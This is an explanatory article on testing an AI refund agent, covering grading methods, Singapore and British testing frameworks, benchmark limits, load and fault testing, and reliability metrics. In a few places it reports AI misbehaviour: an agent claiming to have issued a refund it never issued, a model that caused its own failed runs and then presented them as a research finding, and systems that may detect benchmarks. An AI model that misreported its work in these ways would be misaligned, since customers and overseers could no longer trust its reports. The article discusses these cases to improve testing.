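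Singapore AISI suggests using criteria when there is no reference answer, such as that an email contains no personal addresses or that the agent used the email tool. It would apply criteria to the steps an agent takes as well as to the outcome, because an agent might pay the right refund after opening another customer's order. It also wants testers to compare what an agent did with what it claims to have done. An agent might tell a customer that it has issued a refund when it hasn't, and the customer may not find out for days.

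How strictly to check the sequence of steps depends on the agent. If the shop requires an identity check before any refund, the tester should check that the steps happened in that order. If the agent may look up the purchase and the policy in either order, a test that requires a fixed sequence would fail correct work, so the tester should check the final state of the database instead.

### Rules, people and models as graders

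Fixed rules take few resources to run and give the same result every time, which makes them the best choice for checking refunds and dates. They are poor at checking meaning. BLEU and ROUGE, two common measures for text, count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, so they would score "We have refunded you" and "We have not refunded you" as very similar.

Singapore AISI considers people the most reliable graders, but too slow and expensive for large numbers of answers. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from ordinary jobs, even human graders agreed on which piece of work was better only 70% of the time, according to the economics podcast Justified Posteriors. If one piece was always better, and graders had to choose and made their mistakes independently, each grader would have been right about 82% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste rather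 than error.

AI graders can mark thousands of free-text answers. Singapore AISI warns that their marks can vary from run to run and that they may have the same biases as the system under test. Fine-tuned graders, which get extra training for the job, are more precise, but they are costly and don't transfer well to other tasks. AI graders also tend to favour their own output, so the shop has good reason not to use the agent's own model to mark the agent.

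A tester can partly correct for an AI grader's mistakes. Suppose people check a sample of the grader's marks and find that it passes 95% of good explanations and 20% of bad ones. If 90% of the agent's explanations are good, the grader will pass 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 87.5% of them. To recover the true figure, the tester subtracts the 20% from the 87.5% and divides by the difference between the two pass rates, which gives (0.875 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.90.

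The correction matters when comparing two agents. This grader would give an agent with 80% good explanations a score of 80%, but a true gap of ten points between two agents would appear as seven and a half. The correction works only if the people who checked the sample were right and the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both agents. If engineers have tuned one agent to score well with this grader, the rates will differ.

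Singapore AISI advises using rules for whatever is objective and AI graders for the rest, with narrow criteria and checks on the grader itself. For example, it is much safer to ask an AI grader "Does the reply give the correct last day for a return?" than "Is this a good reply?"

### The Singapore procedure and the British framework

Singapore AISI published its procedure on 8 July 2026, adapting it from a starter kit by the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The institute argues that a model's high score on a public leaderboard doesn't show that a product built on it is fit to launch. Its examples of failure could also happen at our shop: a chatbot that makes up a refund policy, an agent that pays the wrong refund, and one that claims to have done something it hasn't.

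The tester first lists what the system can do, how each ability could go wrong, which safeguards exist and what would happen if they failed. This list determines how much testing the system needs. The tester then builds an isolated copy of the real set-up, with the same tools, filters and memory of past conversations.

The next step is to choose the test cases, metrics and graders. Singapore AISI advises listing every category of request and then choosing cases from each, which is the same idea as equivalence classes in software testing. It also suggests trying a small sample first, because a mistake in the test is easier to fix after 20 conversations than after 2,000. The metrics should include response time and cost per successful task as well as accuracy.

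After the run, the tester breaks the results down by category and reads the logs of the failures to find their causes. The shop has to fix and retest any failure it has declared unacceptable, whatever the overall score. For other failures, the tester can compare the agent with its previous version, with human staff or with similar products. The test cases then become a regression suite after launch.

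The British framework is broader but less detailed. Boban lists 21 qualities to check, 11 principles and nine modules of tests, for anything from a simple set of rules to an autonomous agent. Testing starts at the planning stage and continues until the system is retired. A team focused on AI could easily forget some of the qualities, such as whether disabled people can use the product and whether engineers can update it safely.

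Boban also recommends an operational acceptance test, which checks whether staff can control the system once it is live. For the refund agent, the shop would measure how long it takes to shut the agent down completely and how often staff override or reverse its decisions. The framework includes a warning that staff who rarely handle refunds may lose the skills they need to catch the agent's mistakes.

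The Singapore procedure is probably the better starting point for a shop that rents its model, because much of the British framework concerns training data and model development, which the shop can't see. The Singapore procedure also gives more guidance on agents and graders. The shop can then use the British list to check for qualities it has missed. The two use different terms. Boban uses "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the model, while Singapore AISI uses "evaluation" for both.

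### What happened when outsiders tested real products

Singapore has tried this kind of testing on products in use. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and, according to TechNode Global, from ten industries.

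The pilot in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025) had rules that kept it close to ordinary use. Each product had to contain at least one large language model or a model that also handles images or sound, and had to be live or on its way to launch. The testers had to come from outside the organisations that built or deployed the product, and they had to run technical tests on the whole application. Reviewing paperwork or testing the model alone was not enough. The products included an airport assistant, an assistant for money-laundering investigations, a summariser of medical reports and a customer-service chatbot.

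What to test depended heavily on the setting. A clinic can tolerate far fewer errors than a customer-service desk, so a tester can't use the same list of risks and limits for both. The AI Verify Foundation also notes that connecting a model to existing data and processes creates more places where something can fail. Human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. This makes such testing hard to do cheaply.

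Singapore AISI, which uses the pilot's cases to illustrate its procedure, also describes some practical difficulties. Realistic test data is harder to create than it looks, and the quality of automated graders is "a big challenge". Testers may need custom software to connect to a product, or may have to work on the owner's premises if the data is confidential.

The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025 (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors and 12 places (AI Verify Foundation, *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*, 2026). The 30 applications probably include the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13.

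In one of the 13, which is close to our example, the testing firm Vulcan examined a retail chatbot that answers customers only from a list of approved questions and answers. With this restriction, its owner has avoided much of the refund agent's risk. Vulcan also tested an internal chatbot for the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikorn bank in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. A tester from outside Thailand might not have thought of all these equivalence classes.

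The pilot and sandbox show that outside testing of finished products is practical in many industries. They can't show how reliable such products are in general, because organisations willing to let outsiders test a live product are probably more careful than most.

### High on benchmarks, below standard at work

A shop might still hope to save effort by renting the model with the best benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI has used its own staff's tasks to test how well such scores predict performance on real work.

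In the first round, in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on data centres. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

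A score of 65% was still a failure by Epoch's standards. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a manager would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Epoch did drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time.

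In November, Epoch tested newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of its index, which combines many benchmarks. But Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

However, Epoch's test is small and reflects one organisation's idea of good work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its weakness in software engineering. A model that leads overall can therefore be a poor choice for a particular job. Neither set of tasks covers customer service, so the shop will have to write its own.

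### Twelve test cases for the refund agent

Suppose the shop refunds ordinary purchases up to and including day 30, and gifts up to day 60. For late deliveries, it counts the days from arrival. It passes refund requests above £150 to staff. The cases below apply the methods to this policy.

| Case | Right result | Method | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A tester calls the refund tool directly and asks for £150.01 | The tool rejects the request | Unit test | Rule |
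| 2. The database shows a purchase on 03/12/2026; the customer writes on 10 December | Full refund | Integration test | Rule |
| 3. A customer returns a £40 kettle on day 30 | Refund of £40 | Boundary value | Rule |
| 4. The same customer writes on day 31 instead | No refund | Boundary value | Rule |
| 5. A parcel ordered 40 days ago arrived 15 days ago | Full refund | Equivalence class | Rule |
| 6. An angry customer with poor English returns a £160 gift on day 45 | The agent passes the case to staff and pays nothing | Combinatorial test | Rule |
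| 7. Case 3 with a different customer name | Same decision as case 3 | Metamorphic test | Rule |
| 8. Case 3 with two kettles | Twice the refund in case 3 | Metamorphic test | Rule |
| 9. A customer sends 5,000 random characters | No refund; the agent asks what the customer needs | Fuzzing | Rule for the refund; AI for the reply |
| 10. A customer asks on day 35 for the "loyalty exception" that an old version invented | No refund and no invented policy | Regression test | Rule for the refund; AI for the reply |
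| 11. After case 6, the customer asks whether the money is on its way | The agent says that staff have yet to decide | System test | AI, with a person checking a sample |
| 12. Returns staff replay ten old complaints | They would accept each outcome | Acceptance test | People |

A program can mark the first eight cases on its own, so the shop can repeat them often. Cases 7 and 8 need to be paired with case 3, because an agent that refuses everyone would pass both of them but fail case 3.

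The shop can expand its 12 cases to 200 by varying their wording and details. Singapore AISI recommends this approach, starting from a small, high-quality set. Someone who handles returns should then compare the new cases with real customer messages, because all 200 may otherwise share the style of whoever wrote the first 12.

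## Testing load, faults and interoperability with methods from network testing

The twelve test cases for the refund agent each involve one customer, so they don't test how it performs in the January rush, when up to 600 people use it at once. Engineers who test network equipment have worked on testing under heavy load for more than thirty years, and have agreed on how to measure load so that buyers can compare results from different makers.

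### How network tests became comparable

In the early 1990s, someone choosing between two routers (devices that pass data between networks) had little reason to trust either maker's figures. Bradner (1991), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Network Interconnection Devices*, complained that vendors engaged in "specsmanship", with much "smoke & mirrors" to confuse the user. The document, also known as RFC 1242, came from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. It only defines terms. Four of them are especially useful here, and all concern frames, the units of data that a device passes on:

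- Throughput is the highest rate at which the device drops none of the frames sent to it.
- Latency is the delay inside the device. For a device that stores each frame before forwarding it, the clock starts when the frame's last bit arrives and stops when its first bit leaves.
- Frame loss rate is the percentage of frames that the device should have forwarded under a steady load but didn't, for lack of resources.
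- Back-to-back frames arrive in a burst, with the smallest gap the network allows, after the device has been idle. The longest burst it survives without loss indicates how much data it can hold while it catches up.

Bradner's definition of throughput allows no lost frames, because a single loss can cause a long delay while the software at either end waits before trying again.

Two laboratories that agree on terms can still measure the same thing in different ways, so *Benchmarking Methodology for Network Interconnect Devices* (Bradner and McQuaid, 1999) sets out measurement procedures. The document, RFC 2544, republished a 1996 text with some network addresses corrected.

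| Test | Procedure | Length and repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Lower the rate after any loss and search for the fastest rate without loss | At least 60 seconds for the final trial; trials during the search may be shorter |
| Latency | Send frames at the throughput rate, tag one after 60 seconds and time it | At least 120 seconds; at least 20 repetitions, averaged |
| Frame loss | Start at the link's maximum rate and go down in steps of 10% or less until two trials in a row lose nothing | At least 60 seconds a trial |
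| Back-to-back | Lengthen or shorten the burst to find the longest one without loss | At least 2 seconds a trial; 50 repetitions, averaged |
| Recovery | Overload the device at 110% of its throughput, halve the rate and time how long it keeps losing frames | At least 60 seconds of overload; several repetitions, averaged |

Testers repeat most of these tests at several frame sizes, from 64 to 1,518 bytes on Ethernet, since a device may handle large frames well and small ones badly. They must not retune the device between tests, and they must report its exact software version and configuration. A vendor can advertise a single throughput figure, but must give the frame size and the link's theoretical limit with it.

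### Measuring speed with the protections on

A firewall can be very fast because it inspects nothing. Balarajah, Rossenhoevel and Monkman (2023) address this problem in RFC 9411, *Benchmarking Methodology for Network Security Device Performance*, which replaced a firewall test from 2003. All three belong to NetSecOPEN (2023), an industry consortium for network security.

The tester configures the device as a customer would, with the recommended protections on, and keeps that configuration for every test. If a recommended protection is off, the tester must explain why in the report and warn that this may have affected the speed. The tester also disables "fail-open" behaviour, in which a device that can't keep up lets traffic through unchecked.

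Before testing the device, the tester runs the traffic generator without it, or with the device doing almost nothing, to check that the generator isn't the bottleneck. During the test, the load rises gradually, stays level for at least 300 seconds and then falls. Only measurements from the level period count. A throughput result is valid only if fewer than 1 in 100,000 transactions fail.

A separate procedure checks whether the protections work under load. The tester sends the device ordinary traffic, at 45% of its maximum for unencrypted web pages plus 45% of its maximum for encrypted ones. The tester then adds attacks on at least 500 known software flaws, at about ten a second, and reports how many attacks the device blocked and any slowdown in the ordinary traffic. The device must not classify any ordinary traffic as an attack.

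The shop's fraud filter would fail the last condition, zero false alarms, because it blocked 8% of legitimate refunds. That condition is probably too strict for a filter that judges language, but the shop can copy the test setup. It would send its 100 attacks during the simulated January rush, with the filter on, and count blocked attacks, blocked customers and late replies in the same run.

However, it can't adopt the whole method. Balarajah and colleagues say their performance tests are not intended for devices that rely on machine learning, and that testers should turn machine-learning features off, which would leave nothing to test in the refund agent.

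### From packets to conversations

The closest equivalent to RFC 2544 for language models is a set of drafts by Madhava Gaikwad, an independent researcher. *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) sets out procedures, and a companion draft, *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), defines the terms. Both are works in progress dated August 2026. In May, the IETF's *Benchmarking Methodology (bmwg)* page listed earlier versions as related to the working group's field, but not as drafts the group had adopted. They therefore have much less authority than the RFCs, though an evaluation body can still use their definitions.

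The table carries the network measures over to AI services, and adds cost and quality, which the RFCs had no need to cover.

| Network measure | Equivalent for an AI service | What to record for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time to first token: the wait before the first piece of text appears | Seconds until the customer sees a reply begin |
| Variation in latency | Slowest-percentile latency: the time within which, say, 95% or 99% of replies finish | Share of messages answered within five seconds |
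| Throughput | Completed tasks per second, within set limits on speed and quality | Correctly settled requests per second |
| Frame loss rate | Error rate: the share of requests that fail or never finish | Error messages, abandoned conversations and endless loops |
| Back-to-back frames | Largest sudden burst that the service handles within its limits | Customers who can write in the same second |
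| None | Cost per successful task | Total cost divided by correctly settled requests |
| None | Quality under load | Refund accuracy at each level of traffic |

Time to first token is a good measure for a chatbot that starts answering at once, but it can make an agent look faster than it is. The refund agent might write "Let me check that for you" within half a second and then take 20 seconds to find the order. Gaikwad therefore also defines task completion latency, which covers every model call and tool call until the user has what they asked for.

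Averages can hide slow replies. If 95 replies take two seconds and five take 40, the average is 3.9 seconds, which is within a five-second limit. Percentiles show the slow replies but need more data. Gaikwad asks for at least 1,000 requests to estimate the 99th percentile, and 10,000 for the 99.9th.

The tester also has to decide how simulated customers behave when the agent slows down. In a closed-loop test, a fixed number of customers each wait for a reply before writing again, so a slow agent receives fewer messages and the test never pushes it past its capacity. In an open-loop test, new messages keep arriving however slow the agent is. The January rush is mostly open-loop, because new customers don't know that others are waiting. Gaikwad requires open-loop traffic to measure how delay grows with load.

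Results also depend on which parts of the system the tester times. A model running alone will usually look faster than the same model behind a login check and a fraud filter, and an agent that also looks up orders will be slower still. Gaikwad requires testers to declare which of these they measured and forbids direct comparison between them. A developer's advertised speed is often for the model alone, so the shop can't compare it with its own limit of five seconds for the whole agent.

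To measure how much delay the filter adds, the shop could follow Gaikwad's procedure for safety filters. The tester sends harmless messages with all filters off, with only the input filter on, with only the output filter on, and with all filters on. The tester repeats this at 25%, 50% and 75% of capacity, because a delay that nobody notices on a quiet day may matter when the queue is long.

The mix of messages matters as much as their number. *Benchmarking Workload Profiles for Large Language Model Serving* (Mondal and Gaikwad, 2026) defines 25 kinds of workload, from sorting text into categories to chains of calls in which each depends on the one before. A system tuned for chat may do poorly at summarising documents. The refund agent mostly runs chains, since it has to find the order before it can apply the policy. A good load test for it would mix short questions with long complaints, partly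 because a long complaint can delay the short questions queued behind it.

The largest gap in the drafts is answer quality. Gaikwad leaves the accuracy of answers out of the test procedures, and Mondal and Gaikwad exclude correctness from the workload profiles, though testers may report whether structured output is valid. The companion terminology does define "agentic goodput" as the share of tasks that an agent completes successfully within its declared objectives. A wrong answer doesn't count towards it, but each tester has to decide what is wrong.

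The cost measure should likewise divide the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Suppose each attempt to settle a request costs the shop 24p. If 90% of attempts succeed, each success costs 26.7p, which is within the plan's limit of 30p. If only 75% succeed during the rush, each success costs 32p, which exceeds the limit even though each attempt still costs 24p.

### MLPerf Inference

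MLCommons, the consortium that drew up the AI Reliability Map, also runs MLPerf Inference, the best-known speed test for AI hardware and the software that drives it. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies run the same trained models and submit their results for publication in regular rounds.

A shared program generates the load in several scenarios. In the single-stream scenario, it sends a new query only when the last one finishes, as a phone app might. In the multi-stream scenario, it sends several inputs together. In the server scenario, queries arrive at random times, and the score is the highest query rate at which the system stays within a latency limit. In the offline scenario, all the data is available at once, and the test measures how fast the system processes it.

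The latency limits cover nearly all replies, including slow ones. In the round published in April 2025, the interactive test of Llama 2 70B, an openly available language model, required a first token within 450 milliseconds and an average of no more than 40 milliseconds for each later token, both at the 99th percentile.

MLPerf also sets minimum accuracy levels, because engineers can speed up a model by storing its numbers less precisely, which can make its answers less accurate. In the "closed" division, where everybody runs an equivalent model, a system usually has to reach at least 99% of the reference version's accuracy, and 99.9% in some tests. If the reference scores 80 points, the 99% minimum is 79.2, so a system scoring 79 falls short, however fast it is.

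Submitters provide their code and system descriptions along with their scores. Other submitters, who are often competitors, review these before publication and can object. MLCommons also has some systems audited. Competitors have the knowledge and motive to find tricks, but they may be less motivated to question a practice they all share.

MLPerf can help someone buying servers to run a model. It is of little direct use to our shop, which rents its model and can't choose the hardware. But the shop does need to combine a latency limit with an accuracy floor, as MLPerf does, and it can set both for its own agent.

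### A search for the highest acceptable load

Suppose the shop has fixed the agent's early mistakes and now wants to know how much traffic the agent can handle. All the figures in this example are invented. In the January rush, each of the 600 customers writes about once every 30 seconds, which makes 20 messages a second. The agent sends the model about four requests for each message, so the model receives about 80 requests a second.

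The tester takes three limits from the shop's plan. The agent must answer at least 95% of messages within five seconds, grant at least 97% of refunds due and grant no more than 2% of refunds not due. The agent passes at a given load only if it meets all three limits.

After a warm-up, each trial holds the load level for 300 seconds. Each customer writes about five messages, and the shop owes half of the customers a refund. A trial at 80 requests a second includes about 1,200 conversations. The tester starts at 80, which passes, then tries 120, which fails. Each later trial uses the load halfway between the highest that has passed and the lowest that has failed.

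| Trial | Requests a second | Answered within five seconds | Refunds due that it granted | Refunds not due that it granted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 99% | 98.5% | 1.0% | Pass |
| 2 | 120 | 81% | 93.0% | 5.0% | Fail |
| 3 | 100 | 98% | 98.1% | 1.3% | Pass |
| 4 | 110 | 96% | 97.2% | 3.4% | Fail |
| 5 | 105 | 97% | 97.6% | 1.7% | Pass |

The highest load that passed is 105 requests a second, so the limit appears to be between 105 and 110. A load of 105 is about 31% more than the rush needs, or enough for roughly 790 customers at once. Three more trials would narrow the gap to less than one request a second, but the shop has little need for that precision.

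At 110, the agent was fast enough to pass a test that measured only speed, but it still failed. The logs show that order lookups had begun to time out and that the agent sometimes guessed the purchase date instead of waiting.

The pass at 105 is uncertain. The agent granted 13 of about 787 refunds that were not due, and three more would have broken the limit. In a search like this, one unlucky trial can also cause every later trial to be run in the wrong range. Network testers have a similar problem with routers that run as software on ordinary computers, where results vary more from trial to trial. According to the IETF, a newer search method called MLRsearch allows several short trials at each load and tolerates a set percentage of trials with higher loss. The shop could at least repeat the trials at 105 and 110 a few times before relying on them.

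Finally, the tester can adapt the recovery test from RFC 2544. The tester sends the agent about 116 requests a second, 110% of its limit, for a minute, then halves the rate and times how long the agent takes to meet all three limits again. Unlike a router, which just loses the frames it drops under load, an agent may have left refunds half finished, so the tester also checks the database for customers the agent never paid or paid twice.

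### Soak tests and deliberate faults

A soak test can catch problems that a short trial misses because they take hours or days to develop. The tester runs the system at an ordinary load for that long and compares its performance at the end with its performance at the beginning. Programs may slowly use up memory, logs may fill a disk, and the password that lets the agent read orders may expire on the second night. If the agent keeps notes on past conversations, the notes may also grow, giving the model more to read before each reply. In a 72-hour soak test, the shop would plot refund accuracy, reply time and cost per conversation for each hour and look for a trend.

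In fault injection, the tester deliberately breaks one part of a system and observes how the rest responds. Bradner and McQuaid described a simple version for routers, in which the tester cuts the power for ten seconds and times the restart. An agent depends on many more parts that can fail than a router does.

| Fault | What the tester does | Right behaviour | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
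| A tool times out | Holds back the refund tool's confirmation for 60 seconds after it has paid the customer | The agent checks whether the refund went through before trying again | The agent pays twice |
| A tool returns malformed data | Deletes the purchase date from an order | The agent passes the case to staff | The agent invents a date |
| A tool disappears | Removes the order lookup in the middle of a conversation | The agent tells the customer that it can't check the order now | The agent believes whatever date the customer gives |
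| A protection fails | Switches off the fraud filter | The agent holds refunds until the filter is back | The agent pays refunds unchecked, like a firewall that fails open |

The shop should test each fault many times, since the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Some fixes belong in ordinary code. For example, if each refund carries a unique reference, the refund tool can block a second payment with the same reference, whatever the agent does.

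Faults and load also make each other worse. If the agent retries each failed lookup three times and every lookup starts to fail, the database gets four times its usual traffic when it is least able to handle it. The tester should therefore test each fault first on a quiet system and then at 80 requests a second.

Such tests belong on an isolated copy. The IETF published RFC 6815, whose title calls the use of RFC 2544 on production networks "considered harmful". With a rented model, complete isolation is rarely possible, because the requests still go to the provider's computers. The shop needs the provider's permission for a large test, and without it may measure only the provider's limit on each customer's traffic.

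### Do products from different makers work together?

Conformance testing checks one product against a written standard, while interoperability testing connects products from different makers and checks that they work together. Both are necessary because standards often contain options and ambiguities that careful engineers can interpret differently.

The University of New Hampshire has run an interoperability laboratory for network equipment since 1988. Competing companies send it their products, and its staff, many of them students, test whether the products follow the standards and work with each other. A neutral laboratory can keep equipment from many makers in one place more easily than any single maker could, and it has no reason to blame one side when a connection fails.

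Makers also meet at test events, often called plugfests, where their engineers connect products in pairs and fix what they can on the spot. Ten products make 45 pairs, which takes nine rounds of five. Organisers commonly keep the results confidential so that companies will bring unfinished products. This secrecy helps engineers find faults early, but it leaves buyers with no results to compare.

Agents now have their own protocols. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents pass tasks to one another. Both projects have software for conformance testing, which checks a product against the protocol's specification. However, no established laboratory seems to test finished agents the way the University of New Hampshire's laboratory tests network equipment.

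An evaluation body could organise a plugfest for agents without much difficulty, but it would have to check meaning as well as format. For example, the shop's agent might ask a courier's agent whether a parcel has arrived and receive the reply "delivered: 3 December". The courier uses "delivered" for arrival at the local depot, but the shop's agent interprets it as arrival at the customer's door. It therefore starts counting the 30 days too early, and the customer gets the wrong decision even though every message follows the protocol. The event should also cover cancelled tasks, different versions of the protocol and agents that stop replying partway through a task.

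### Where the comparison with networks breaks down

Test equipment can check packets automatically because each has one correct delivery. Bradner and McQuaid recommend numbering the test frames so that the equipment can count every frame that goes missing, arrives twice or arrives out of order. Testers can check refunds against the shop's database in a similar way, but explanations need graders. People could check a sample from each level of load.

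The tolerances also differ. RFC 9411 allows fewer than 1 failed transaction in 100,000, while the shop accepts 2 wrong refunds in 100, which is 2,000 times as many. A network engineer who sees a few failures can usually conclude that the device is overloaded. The refund agent makes some mistakes even when it serves one customer at a time, so the tester has to measure its accuracy at low load before blaming errors on traffic.

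Requests to an agent also vary much more than frames in the work they require. A router does about the same work for any two frames of 1,518 bytes, but an agent may send the model one request for one customer message and twenty for another of the same length. Because the agent's behaviour determines the number of requests, a new version that checks orders more carefully could reduce the number of customers it can serve on the same computers.

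Repeating identical messages can make a system look faster than it would be in normal use. Many providers store their processing of the start of a prompt and reuse it when another request begins the same way, so the reply starts sooner. Gaikwad warns that a system may also detect a benchmark and give it special treatment, and advises testers to vary the workload and check results against real traffic.

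The most awkward difference for the shop is that it doesn't control the model. A laboratory can keep a router and test it again next year with the same software, but a provider can update a hosted model, move it to other computers or give it less capacity at busy times without telling anyone. So the 105 requests a second that the shop measured in November may not be available in January.

The shop can reduce this risk but not remove it. It can ask for a fixed model version and guaranteed capacity in its contract, and run the load test at different hours and on different days. It can also send the same 50 test conversations at the beginning and end of every test session. If refund accuracy or reply time on those 50 has clearly changed under the same load, the cause may be outside the shop, and the tester should investigate before comparing the session's results with older ones.

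## Measuring reliability with repeated trials

The shop plans to run most of its scripted conversations with the agent only once and then average the results. That average can't show whether the agent would make the same decisions if the shop ran the conversations again.

### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose the shop is choosing between two agents that each make the right decision 90% of the time. (The shop's figures are still invented.) The steady agent always fails on the one case in ten that involves a gift and always succeeds on the rest. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every case.

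If each agent tries the same randomly chosen case eight times, the erratic agent has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of getting all eight right. The steady agent has a 90% chance, because it fails only when the case involves a gift.

Researchers write the chance that all of k tries succeed as pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds as pass@k. Suppose a steady agent solves the same 90% of tasks on every try, so it scores 90% on both pass^8 and pass@8. An erratic agent, whose results vary between tries, can score lower than that on pass^8 but almost 100% on pass@8. A benchmark that reports only pass@k can therefore make an erratic agent look better than a steady one.

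Over a month, both agents make the same number of mistakes. But the shop can send every gift case to staff and leave the rest to the steady agent. It can't do this with the erratic agent, which could get any type of case wrong. Customers can also exploit the erratic agent by asking again. Someone who isn't owed a refund has a 57% chance of getting one within eight tries.

The two agents also need different remedies. If the shop runs the model three times on each case and takes the majority decision, the erratic agent improves from 90% to 97%, but the steady agent stays at 90% because it makes the same mistake all three times.

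### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 paper by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It leaves out deliberate attacks, and "safety" means only how much harm an agent does when it fails at a legitimate task.

The four dimensions come from industries in which failures kill people. American aviation rules require flight-critical software to behave identically every time, and the regulator's target is at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail. Car makers test how a vehicle responds when a sensor fails. None of these industries would accept an average success rate as proof that a system is dependable.

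The Princeton researchers propose twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What testers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across identical runs |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How often each run uses each kind of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of steps in each run |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls in each run |
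| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy after harmless changes to data formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and confidence on failures |
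| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence and result on each task, as a squared difference |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | Severity of the violations that occur |

To measure outcome consistency, the tester runs each task several times and finds the share of successes, p. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. Because an agent that fails every time also scores 1, the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

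The score is also a little too high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent that decided by tossing a coin would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five tosses often land mostly on one side by chance.

The two action metrics can differ sharply. If the refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy and pays on one run, but reads the policy before looking up the order on the next, the mix of actions is identical and scores 1. The sequence scores a third, because two of the three steps have changed position. That may not matter to the shop, but it would matter to an auditor who had to confirm that every identity check came before the payment.

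To measure predictability, the tester asks the agent after each task how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues use a Brier-based score as the overall measure of predictability, but this score partly rewards accuracy. An agent that says "90%" every time and is right 90% of the time scores 0.91, while an agent that says "50%" every time and is right half the time scores 0.75. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use either agent's confidence to decide which refunds a person should check.

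The safety score multiplies how often the agent breaks a rule by how bad the violations are, and subtracts the result from 1. Two severe violations in 100 tasks give 0.98, and so do eight minor ones. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. For the same reason, the shop should look at the frequency and severity of violations separately.

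### What the Princeton researchers found

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, including refunds and cancellations, which is close to the work of the shop's agent.

The researchers ran each model five times on each task. They also reworded every task five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing and changed the format of the data. Where they could, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Results still varied between runs, partly because of how the provider's computers group requests. Testers therefore still need repeated trials when the temperature is zero.

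Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded. Calibration has improved in recent models, but on GAIA they have become no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

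Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, which should worry the shop. Severe violations were rare.

The study is a fairly narrow basis for judging current agents. After dropping tasks with errors, the researchers had only 26 left on τ-bench, so one task changes a score by almost four percentage points. They used one set-up for each benchmark and a language model to judge safety. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

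### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers published in November, tests newer models. Its 544 questions are tasks that are easy for most people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

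The researchers gave 18 models six tries at each question. Their main measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 tries right, with four tries at each of the four questions in a family. A single mistake lowers the score sharply. If a model gets five of six tries right on one question, only five of the 15 ways to choose four tries avoid the mistake, so its score for that question is a third.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 tries at a question had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29 points behind on the stricter measure.

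The 86% is higher than the 61% (0.97¹⁶) we would expect if every try were equally likely to fail. Like the steady agent, the models made many of their mistakes on particular questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

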